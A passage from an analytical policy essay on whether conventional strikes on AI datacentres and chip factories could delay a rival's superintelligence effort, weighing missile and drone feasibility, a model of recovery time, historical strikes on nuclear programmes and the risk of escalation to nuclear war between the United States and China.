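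A submarine also carries few missiles. By the earlier arithmetic, even if 90 per cent got through, it would take 24 missiles to stop one site with eight critical aim points, and 720 to stop 30 such sites. China had six nuclear-powered attack submarines in 2023, according to the Pentagon, and has launched more since. These submarines could perhaps stop a few sites if they crossed an ocean that the US Navy watches closely.

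Russia has better long-range conventional weapons than China. Its bombers carry the Kh-101, a cruise missile with a range of at least 2,500 km, and its newest attack submarines can each carry about 32 cruise missiles, enough to stop one site under the same assumptions. American commanders have warned Congress for years that Russia could use these weapons against North America. But Russia has been firing most of its cruise missiles at Ukraine, and it has few bombers.

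Middle powers have fewer options. Britain and France have submarines that can fire cruise missiles at land targets, but both are American allies. North Korea has missiles that can probably reach the whole United States, but there is no evidence that they are accurate enough to damage a datacentre with a conventional warhead. Iran has no missile that can reach the American mainland.

### What the United States could shoot down

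The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a small attack by intercontinental missiles, mainly from North Korea. They may not work against the DF-27. An American intelligence document leaked in 2023 described a test in which the missile carried a hypersonic glide vehicle, which would fly too low for these interceptors.

Defences against cruise missiles are thinner. Fighters are on alert at a few bases, and short-range missile batteries protect Washington, but most of the country has no permanent ground-based air defences. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021) estimated that covering the contiguous United States would cost roughly $75 billion to $465 billion over 20 years. Protecting a few dozen datacentre campuses would cost much less, though every battery would have to distinguish missiles from civilian aircraft.

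Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, is supposed to fill these gaps. His January 2025 order covered ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, and included critical infrastructure among the things to defend. That May, he put the cost at $175 billion and promised that the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, which many experts doubt. In August 2026, Balents wrote in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that the Pentagon had not yet applied Golden Dome's emphasis on resilience to AI datacentres. Even a finished system would do little against a drone launched from a few kilometres away.

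### Drones launched from inside the country

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that its agents had hidden in lorries and driven close to the airfields. One base was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months to plan and used 117 drones.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Analysts who studied commercial satellite images counted around a dozen destroyed. By that count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed. Nearly all the wrecks were at two of the five bases it tried to attack.

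Several features of the operation would apply to an attack on American datacentres. Defences designed to stop missiles and bombers coming from abroad would have very little time to react to drones launched nearby, and much of a datacentre's equipment stands in the open, as did the bombers targeted in the operation. American bases have trouble with drones too. General Gregory Guillot, who commands the forces that defend North America, told the Senate in February 2025 that the military had detected 350 unauthorised drones over about 100 installations in the previous year.

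Other features of Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers would not carry over so well to datacentres. A parked bomber is a single machine full of fuel, and Russia no longer makes the types it lost. A datacentre campus has many halls and spare equipment, and its owner can replace a damaged cooling unit. Ukraine was also already at war with Russia, whereas China would have to keep agents and weapons hidden in the United States for months in peacetime, knowing that the discovery of one team could expose the rest.

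Scale is the greatest difficulty. Suppose 90 per cent of the drones work, 90 per cent of those get through, and each has a 40 per cent chance of disabling its aim point. The attacker would need 48 drones to stop one site with eight critical aim points, so a force as large as Ukraine's could stop two such sites. Stopping thirty would take 1,440 drones, about 12 times as many as Ukraine used.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex

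The closest precedent so far for an attack on an AI training site is a Ukrainian drone strike on the night of 7–8 October 2026. The drones hit a machine-tool plant at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, that houses a datacentre belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. The datacentre held two of the company's supercomputers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex confirmed a fire there and suspended operations.

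Drones hit a second Yandex datacentre, in Kaluga, the next day. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "very difficult" to predict when equipment at its datacentres would work again. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* reports a third attack, in Vladimir on 11 October, and a claim, which Yandex has not confirmed, that all three of the company's supercomputers were out of action. It is unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at the Sasovo datacentre or at the plant around it, which does defence work.

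The two machines at Sasovo had about 2,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older type, judging by the computing power that Centrum.cz reports. That is 2.5 per cent of the number on the hypothetical 100,000-chip campus. Yandex used its supercomputers to train its language model, and sanctions will make any lost chips hard to replace, so even a small cluster can matter to a country that has few. Losing 2,500 chips could have very little effect on an American company.

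### Protecting American datacentres

Datacentre owners can use radar and cameras to detect an approaching drone, according to Scientific American. Stopping it is harder, because the law generally forbids them to jam it or shoot it down without official permission.

The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April, would change this by letting private owners of critical infrastructure stop drones themselves. A House version followed in June. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, reports that the Senate bill specifically names nuclear power stations, important substations and grid control centres. Datacentres are not in that list, but the House version could extend to them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *GOP Rep Wants To Give America's Power Plants, Data Centers An Anti-Drone*. Protecting substations would also help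 datacentres that draw power from the grid.

The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), introduced in May, would require only a strategy for defending datacentres and the people nearby. Its sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, represents part of northern Virginia, where some constituents live within 100 feet (30 metres) of a datacentre. His office counts more than 4,000 datacentres in the United States. Few of them train frontier models, so a strategy that protected them all equally would waste most of its money.

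The Federal Aviation Administration has also proposed restrictions on drone flights over infrastructure. *Senate Bill and FAA May Expand Airspace Protection and Counter Drone Options* (2026), by the American law firm Woods Rogers, likens these to no-trespassing zones, with civil and sometimes criminal penalties. The restrictions might make a suspicious drone easier to recognise, but would not deter a foreign state that had already decided to attack.

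Local police and firefighters would be the first to respond to an attack. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 opinion article by a former police officer, warns that they may not know how important the building is. On Congress's orders, the Pentagon has set up a new committee to assess rival countries' AI and the risks to infrastructure. Balents says the committee must report by January 2027.

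### American sites abroad

A hostile state can reach some American-owned datacentres without crossing an ocean. Iran has already hit Amazon datacentres in the Gulf, where American companies and their partners plan much larger AI campuses. Vogt and Kollars point to other American-owned datacentres in the Nordic countries, Taiwan and the Malaysian state of Johor. Northern Norway and Finland are close to Russia, and Johor is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, well within range of the DF-26 missile.

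Being in range does not make an attack likely. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and expect it to use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies their datacentres there. They think Russia may prefer sabotage short of open war, at least until it is fighting NATO. Striking these sites would do more to hurt American companies than to stop American AI, as long as most American compute stays in the United States. That would change if a developer moved a decisive training run to the Gulf for its cheap energy.

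### Almost infeasible, or cheap?

A pre-emptive Chinese strike to hold back American AI would probably be almost infeasible. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, with forces much less able to fight far from home. It has no known conventional means of delivering 720 weapons to the American interior. Attacking the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips would also cut off a source of chips for China's own developers.

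Others think an attack would be cheap. Henry Rogers argues in The National Interest (reported in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg) that anyone who wants to harm the United States can now buy what they need online. He thinks clusters of datacentres in places such as northern Virginia and Dallas make coordinated attacks easier. *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026) also describes concentrated infrastructure as a security risk.

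Rogers is probably right that a few drones could interrupt a datacentre. A covert team might shut down one or two campuses, but developers could carry on at others, so this would not stop American AI. The attack would be worth the risk to China only if the decisive training run was at one of those campuses and China knew which one. China might instead use cyberattacks, since its Volt Typhoon hacking campaign gained access to American infrastructure. The Department of War thinks Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt a gas pipeline for days to weeks, which might also shut down a campus that generates its own power from gas.

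China would also lose a larger share of its compute than the United States in a tit-for-tat exchange. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's database, and China has 15 per cent. If each country lost an amount equal to a tenth of the database's total, the United States would lose about an eighth of its compute and China would lose two-thirds. Russia and Iran have far less AI compute to lose, so the threat of a matching strike on their datacentres would deter them less.

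## How long would a successful strike delay the rival?

Even if every weapon hits its target, the attacker gains only time, because the rival can repair its sites, get new chips and try again. The proponents of MAIM accept this. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage will hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can agree on something more stable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Oscar Delaney, puts the claim more strongly, saying that countries would "forcibly prevent" their rivals from racing to superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a key assumption is that interrupting a project in time will forestall smarter-than-human AI.

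### A model of the delay

A model published in July 2026 is a rare attempt to quantify the delay. Its author had mentoring from Delaney and feedback from Khoja, who are on opposite sides of the argument. The calculation has four steps.

1. Set a target. This is the "effective compute" a project needs to reach a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for the efficiency of the software. A developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the calculations has doubled the effective compute of its chips.
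2. Forecast each country's compute. World growth comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and Epoch AI's data show how chips are divided among sites. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute. The author cuts this to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.
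3. Add software progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More compute allows more experiments, which improve the software faster, and eventually AI systems do much of the research.
4. Remove the chips that a strike destroys, run the forecast again and compare the dates. The difference is the delay.

The author then varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether it keeps striking, and whether the victim's government pools the surviving chips in one project.

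### Why new chips soon outnumber the lost ones

In the model, destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's existing compute in one attack delays superintelligence very little, because compute grows so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total doubles every year. It would add another 100 units in the next year and 200 the year after, so a strike that destroyed 90 units would remove less than the country would add in the next year.

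| Compute the project needs | When it would have had it | Delay if the strike destroys 50% | Delay if the strike destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | Now | 7 months | 11 months |
| 200 units | In 1 year | 4 months | 6 months |
| 400 units | In 2 years | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| 800 units | In 3 years | 1 month | 2 months |

A strike just before the decisive training run therefore delays the project most, while one three years earlier hardly matters. This toy calculation leaves out software and assumes that every new chip arrives on time and has a powered hall to go into. A country already building new campuses could probably provide the halls, unless the attacker hit those campuses too.

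### Chip factories as targets

In the model, the attacker causes a much longer delay if it also stops new chips from being made. Frontier chips come from a handful of factories, and a few more bond the chips to their memory. The author thinks destroying them would remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years. Attacking only the factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacking only the datacentres.

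For example, suppose the same toy country needs 200 units, which it would normally have in a year, and the damage to its factories is permanent.

| Attack | Time to reach 200 units | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | None |
| Destroy 90% of existing chips | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| Cut new supply by 90% | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Both | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Both, then destroy 90% of every new delivery | 7.6 years | 6.6 years |

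The longer estimates of the delay are too high, because nobody would leave the factories in ruins for seven years. The estimates also measure only how long the stock of chips would take to recover, and better software would let the project manage with fewer chips.

Attacking chip factories affects only chips that have not been made yet, so it does not delay a project that already owns all the chips it needs. In the July model, the delay is longest when the attacker strikes early, and it levels off at about the time when governments would first see convincing evidence of dangerous AI. To get the longest delay, a president would therefore have to bomb another country's chip industry when the case for doing so was weakest. Hitting datacentres as well adds little to the maximum delay, but it keeps the attack useful for longer, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on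 new ones.

Other writers have also focused on chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes chip manufacturing as a point of leverage earlier in AI development, and notes that satellite images and electricity use can confirm that a factory has shut down. An article in the US Army War College's journal, covered in insideHPC's *Chip Geopolitics* (2022), suggested that Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening to wreck the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

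A new chip factory takes years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Replacing the machines could also take years. According to *The Geography of Compute*, the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge chips, and it builds only about forty a year. If a war destroyed 100 of them, ASML would need about two and a half years to replace them, even if it supplied no other customers.

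An American attack on China would be different, because the United States would be very unlikely to bomb Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes how American AI has become more dependent on TSMC even as the US government tries to bring chip production home. The United States would instead target factories in China, mainly those of SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker. Export controls have kept extreme-ultraviolet machines out of these factories, so they make AI chips with older equipment and in smaller numbers.

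Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was seeking to localise nearly every part of its chip industry. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also describes strong incentives for a fully self-reliant supply chain. If China succeeds, it will be able to build replacement machines itself, American export controls will do less to slow its recovery from a strike, and its factories will become more important targets.

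### Pooling the surviving chips

The July model's most surprising result is that a country's leading AI developer can have more compute for research after a strike that destroys most of the country's chips. Suppose the country has 100 units of compute, of which the developer owns 20. Under the model's starting assumption, the developer uses 37 per cent of its units to serve customers and has 12.6 left for research. A strike then destroys 80 of the country's 100 units. If the government gives nine-tenths of the remaining 20 to the developer and tells it to stop serving customers, the developer has 18 units for research.

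In the model, pooling chips on this scale nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both datacentres and factories. After a weaker attack on chip supply, the leading project can end up ahead of schedule. The author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into giving one company most of the country's chips.

This result may be too favourable to the victim. China's surviving chips would still be in separate buildings after the government pooled them, and they would be a mixture of Nvidia and domestic models that run different software. They could still run separate experiments, but might be of little use for one large training run. If China took AGI seriously enough to alarm Washington, it might also have pooled its chips before the strike, in which case it would have no such reserve to draw on.

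### One year, three or five?

The author estimates that destroying compute would probably delay the rival by roughly one to five years. But no scenario the author reports produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, even if the attacker destroyed 90 per cent of existing compute and then 90 per cent of whatever came online each month.

The two statements are consistent if the longest delays come from attacks made before most of the chips a project needs have been produced. A single attack on datacentres has so little effect in the model that it probably delays the rival by well under a year. The range of one to five years therefore applies to very large attacks, which the author expects to involve several dozen sites and factories.

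### Which assumptions would lengthen the delay

The model assumes that the victim keeps investing as planned. The author doubts that private companies would, since few investors or insurers want to risk money on datacentres that have just been bombed. If the toy country lost 90 per cent of its chips and then installed only half as many new ones as planned, it would reach 200 units 15 months late instead of six. A government could replace the missing investment, and probably would if it believed its survival was at stake.

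Software matters at least as much. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project left with a tenth of its chips and no new ones could make up the loss in about 27 months through better software alone. If each halving took 16 months, recovery would take about four and a half years. In the July model, software improves much faster near the end, as AI systems take over the research, which is the main reason its delays stay short. Without that acceleration, the delays would be longer. Losing chips also slows research, because researchers have fewer to run experiments on, though the model accounts for this.

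*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reflects the same concern about software. The proposed treaty would limit the size of training runs. Because better algorithms could undermine those limits, it would also restrict research into them, a restriction that bombing cannot enforce.

China has a small share of world compute, so the speed of its recovery would depend on its access to new chips. If world compute doubles in a year, that year's production equals the entire existing stock. A country with 9 per cent of that stock could lose nearly all of it and replace it with less than a tenth of the year's production. On an open market it would need only money. Under strict export controls it would have to rely on its own factories and on smugglers, and recovery could take years. Tight controls would therefore add more delay than a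 second strike on the ruined datacentres. The United States can also tighten controls without a strike, so the strike itself would not account for all of the delay.

### What the bombs would miss

If China has already trained an AGI when the missiles arrive, destroying the training site will not remove it, because the developer keeps copies of the weights at other sites. Suppose each copy of the model needs eight chips to run and China has 100,000 chips. A strike that destroys 90 per cent of them would reduce the number of copies China can run from 12,500 to 1,250. China would get less work out of the system but would still have it. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also publish the weights of their models, so copies of those models already exist on computers worldwide.

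The staff would probably survive as well, unless the attacker targeted them. Israel deliberately killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. But AI research involves far more people, and much of what they know is in published papers and shared code.

#### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies also use compute outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia carrying 60 hard drives of training data. They trained a model there on rented servers with Nvidia chips, then took the results home. An American strike on China would not damage that datacentre, and the United States is very unlikely to bomb Malaysia to stop a Chinese company from renting servers there.

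Washington has easier ways to close this route, such as pressing the host government or making American suppliers check who their customers are. The July model assumes that such pressure partly works. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which AI work American companies can safely put in which countries. A Chinese developer faces the same choice, but also risks a foreign datacentre owner cutting it off on the day of an attack.

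#### Training across several sites

Splitting one training run among distant sites is the most direct way to make each site less valuable, but the sites have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each has to send the other two terabytes of updates after every step. Sending them takes 160 seconds on a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the computation for each step takes 20 seconds, the chips are idle most of the time and the run takes nine times as long.

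The owner can reduce the time spent exchanging updates between sites by building a link 100 times as fast. Each exchange then takes 1.6 seconds, and the exchanges add about 8 per cent to the training time. Exchanging updates only once every 100 steps also limits the added time to about 8 per cent, but the model may learn a little less from each step.

Large companies already use the first method. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained its Gemini 2.5 models across several datacentres, and in November that year Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre to work on the same models. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a version of the second method in January 2025. They cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with little loss of quality, though their largest model had only a few billion parameters. Epoch AI concluded later that year that a company could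 spread a 10-gigawatt training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first because they are simpler.

Spreading a training run over several campuses would perhaps add only a tenth to the training time, plus the price of the fibre, and would make the run much more resilient to a strike. In the earlier example, a run on 100,000 chips had 30 days left. If those chips were divided equally among four campuses, losing one campus would leave 75,000 chips, which would finish the work in 40 days, a delay of only ten. The attacker could also cut the cables between campuses, but crews can usually mend a fibre within days.

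### Bombed nuclear programmes

Nobody has tried to stop an AGI project by force, but states have bombed several nuclear projects. Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981, before it started up. France did not replace it. Iraq then set up a secret and much larger programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said it grew from 400 staff to 7,000. Other experts have questioned much of his testimony, but not his claim that the programme grew. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 study that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein from a vague interest in nuclear weapons to a serious attempt to build one.

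Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Both accounts could be true if the raid closed one route to a weapon but made Saddam try harder on another. How much time the raid gained depends on when the reactor would have led to a bomb, and historians disagree about whether it ever would have.

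Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Syria had depended on North Korean help to build it, and its civil war began four years after the strike.

Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months, in the first American intelligence assessment, to the one to two years that the Pentagon announced in July. Within days of the strikes, Grossi of the IAEA said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. A year later the new site at Pickaxe Mountain still did not look ready, so the shortest estimates now seem too low. But the United States and Israel went back to war with Iran in February 2026, so the delay since then can't be attributed to the June 2025 strikes alone. Iran probably kept its most valuable product throughout, about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium made before the strikes. The equivalent for an AI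 project would be a saved copy of the weights.

These cases suggest that a delay lasts when the victim can't buy replacements, as Iraq could not buy another reactor, or loses the means to continue, as Syria did. China would be unable to buy replacements only for the best chips, and it has a huge electronics industry, far more engineers than Iraq had and plenty of money. Iraq's reaction is the more worrying precedent, because it is not clear that China is making an all-out effort to reach AGI now, and a strike could provoke one.

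### Could a few months be enough?

A short delay could still decide a close race. Wildeford and Delaney described China in 2025 as only about six months behind the United States, and took this as a sign that neither country might gain a decisive lead. A commenter defending MAIM replied under their article that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. For example, if AI systems' capability on some measure doubled every month once they did their own research, a three-month lead would mean eight times the capability, and a six-month lead 64 times.

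The older essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues that every month of lead will also matter for safety, because a government that is well ahead has time to slow down and be careful. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) likewise think democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead, but want them to use it to build datacentres.

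Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections AI systems take months to years to get from automated research to superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and strike. They are responding to David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, who thinks it could take days to weeks. In that case an attacker would have to act before the acceleration began, on much weaker evidence.

The argument also depends on there being a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that American-linked actors have constructed almost all of that story. Chan acknowledges that some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but says that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. If they are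 right, a strike would gain the United States little, because it would delay a project that was not about to overtake its own. It might also persuade China to start racing, much as the strike on Osirak seems to have persuaded Saddam to pursue nuclear weapons more seriously.

The July model's author adds that time gained by bombing is worth less than time gained by agreement, because the victim would probably put its project under military control, move it into hardened sites and spend less effort on safety. An attacker that is behind also has to delay its rival by more than the gap between them. If China were six months behind and a strike delayed the United States by four months, the United States would still finish first.

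## Could an attack on this scale stay conventional?

An American president could order a purely conventional strike, but China would choose which weapons to use in reply, and it has nuclear missiles that can reach the United States. A plan to destroy datacentres with conventional weapons works only if the war that follows also stays conventional.

TechRadar wrote that bombing Chinese datacentres would effectively be a declaration of war. Stokes claims, more cautiously, that it would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. That is right if he means that the United States has not deliberately attacked Chinese territory since China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. The nearest precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the 1999 Kosovo war, which killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and called it a mistake. China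 did not believe the explanation and suspended military talks, but it did not retaliate by force. The United States could not plausibly give the same explanation for firing 48 missiles at a datacentre.

### Where nuclear and conventional forces overlap

Specialists call the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. A study for Carnegie by Russian and Chinese experts describes several forms of it:

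- missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead
- nuclear and conventional units that share bases or support
- non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons, or to the warning and command systems behind them.

An American campaign could run into all of these. American commanders would want to destroy the launchers of China's DF-26 missile early, because it can hit the bomber base on Guam with a conventional warhead. But the DF-26 can also carry a nuclear warhead. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warns in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that American forces might hunt down DF-26s they believed were conventional and accidentally destroy nuclear weapons, which China would see as "extremely escalatory".

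Suppressing air defences means attacking radars and command posts, and outsiders do not know which of these also pass warnings or orders to China's nuclear units. The military fibre-optic network that makes the air defences hard to cut off may carry nuclear orders too.

For much of its flight, a missile heading for an inland Chinese datacentre could look as if it were heading for China's missile silos. China has built three large fields of silos for intercontinental missiles in its north and west, the same broad regions where the government encourages companies to put datacentres.

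### How a campaign could look like an attempt to disarm China

The best-known version of this argument comes from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge. Her *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) considers a conventional war in which the United States attacks China's missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. Her argument has four steps.

1. The attacks destroy or endanger part of China's nuclear force, even if the United States intends only to win the conventional war.
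2. Chinese leaders interpret the losses pessimistically, as leaders at war tend to do.
3. They conclude that the United States may be trying to disarm them with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones.
4. They use a few nuclear weapons, to gain a military advantage or frighten Washington into stopping, because every alternative looks worse.

Talmadge calls the fears in the third step reasonable. One reason for them is that some American strategists do want the ability to destroy much of China's arsenal. She explains in a 2019 Brookings paper that they think this ability would deter China from starting a war and give Washington an advantage in bargaining.

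She has also argued, in Al Majalla's *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, that damage to China's nuclear forces would be "all but guaranteed" if the United States fought as it has over the last 30 years. She was writing about a war over Taiwan, with a naval campaign that a strike on datacentres might not need. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to a datacentre campaign that also attacks air defences and missile launchers on a large scale.

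In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) identifies three ways in which non-nuclear attacks could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. In the first, crisis instability, a state fears losing its nuclear weapons before it can use them. In the second, "misinterpreted warning", a state takes an attack on its radars or communications as preparation for a nuclear strike, when the attacker's reasons were purely conventional. In the third, the "damage-limitation window", a state that hopes to survive a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles or shooting them down may act before it loses the sensors it needs to do so.

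The last of these applies more to the United States than to China. If China answered a raid by attacking American early-warning satellites, Washington would also face pressure to escalate.

### Reasons to expect restraint

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Talmadge thinks its leaders might break that promise, but *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019) gives reasons to think they would keep it. The two political scientists studied Chinese-language sources and, according to The World (2019), spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community. They found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, which would discourage leaders from using even one weapon. China's operational doctrine contained plans only for retaliation.

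This evidence matters because *Article Review 85*, Leveringhaus's (2017) review of Talmadge's article, describes the debate as mostly US-centric. But the people interviewed had an interest in presenting China as restrained, and they spoke before most of its recent nuclear expansion. Cunningham and Fravel also consider Chinese confidence a danger in itself, because leaders who are sure that a war will not go nuclear may miss the signs that it is about to, while American officials are more inclined to believe that nuclear use could stay limited.

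In a letter reproduced in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, disputes Talmadge's assumption that the United States would open a war with a full-scale air and missile assault on China. He had earlier put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". His objection is somewhat reassuring about a single raid, but much less so about an attack on 30 datacentres, which would begin with roughly the kind of assault he thinks Washington would avoid.

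China's growing arsenal should also make its leaders less afraid of losing all of it in an attack. Public estimates gave China fewer than 300 warheads in 2017. The Department of War put the number in the low 600s in 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Even an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would have left fewer than 15 in 2017 and about 30 in 2024, and would leave about 50 in 2030. Not all of these could reach the United States, but a few would be enough to destroy several cities.

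The way China operates the larger force may cancel some of this benefit. The Department of War thinks China is moving towards launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming weapons explode. A hypersonic missile aimed at a datacentre 2,000 km inland would be over land for about 20 minutes. Chinese officers would have to judge within that time whether it was nuclear and what it would hit.

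Recent wars offer some evidence of restraint. Ukraine damaged a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and destroyed about ten bombers from Russia's nuclear forces in 2025. Russia answered with conventional weapons. In May 2025, nuclear-armed India and Pakistan attacked each other's air bases for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. One of India's targets was close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Neither case closely resembles a campaign against 30 Chinese sites, though. Russia had no reason to think that Ukraine could disarm it, and the fighting between India and Pakistan was on a much smaller scale.

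There are also doubts about how firm China's promise is. A 2004 textbook for its missile force discusses lowering the nuclear threshold, at least as a threat, if an enemy threatens conventional attacks on nuclear power stations or major dams. A hidden or buried datacentre might use power sources like these. Stanford FSI's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* reports new research that questions a different restraint, the worldwide abhorrence that is thought to keep leaders from using nuclear weapons.

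### One raid or dozens of targets

The size of the attack would affect both what China believed was happening and how it could respond. The table compares a raid on one site with a campaign against 30, assuming half the missiles get through. The last three rows are judgements.

| | One site | 30 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles needed to stop the datacentres | 48 | 1,440 |
| Attacks on air defences | Perhaps none | Probably hundreds of weapons |
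| What Chinese commanders would see | A small salvo, soon over | Missiles across much of the country while radars and command posts fail |
| Likely response | A limited strike on a base or ship, cyberattacks, trade measures | Large attacks on American bases, ships and satellites |
| Nuclear danger | Low | Much higher, though nobody can put a reliable number on it |

Iran's reply to the bombing of Fordow shows how a limited raid can end. Iran gave advance warning before firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, one for each large bomb the United States had dropped. Both sides then stopped. China might also choose a matching strike, such as one on Guam. But it has far more weapons than Iran, and its leaders might think a symbolic reply would invite another attack.

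The attacked state's leaders would also know who had launched a large missile strike, whereas sabotage or a cyberattack may stay covert, which makes retaliation harder to threaten. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

In a Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars consider a future in which much of a country's economic activity depends on a few dozen very large datacentre campuses. In such a country, an attack on dozens of campuses to stop one AI project could also shut down banks, factories and government services, and the public would probably demand a stronger response.

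Washington could tell Beijing that a raid was over and that it did not intend to attack China's nuclear forces. Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Such a channel would help deliver the message, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it during an attack.

A single raid may also turn into a campaign, because the attacker has to return whenever China restores the site, and even a small risk of general war adds up quickly over repeated raids. If each raid had a 5 per cent chance of starting one, twelve monthly raids would have a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²). The true chance per raid is unknown and would not stay constant.

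### The Chinese reaction in September 2026

Chinese media responded angrily to the CNAS report. Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that both countries are nuclear powers and promised that China would not let "this fantasy succeed", without saying how. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if a country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

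Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese news site, conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy but said that publishing such ideas poisons the atmosphere. It argued that technological competition is no reason for war. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who thought a strike on Chinese datacentres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

Neither article contains a threat of nuclear retaliation or suggests an exception to no first use. Both are commentaries on a hypothetical attack, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a real one. They do suggest that Beijing would tell its public that a strike was an attack on civilians, which would make a mild response harder to defend at home.

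### Does the danger come from the strike or from the race?

Supporters of MAIM have had to answer a similar criticism from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, who argue that threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive", and that a state with poor intelligence about its rival might attack too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter, because a state that gives up its project loses it just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well continue and risk an attack.

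Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first objection mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence. They accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but think these dangers come from the AI race and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja expect agreed warnings, inspections and milder measures that escalate in steps to make an attack less likely.

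Stokes also thinks the race could raise the risk of military conflict, but bombing a datacentre would not necessarily reduce that risk. A threat of sabotage reduces it only if the threat persuades states to slow down more often than it leads to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would, but there is no record of such a threat to test their view against.

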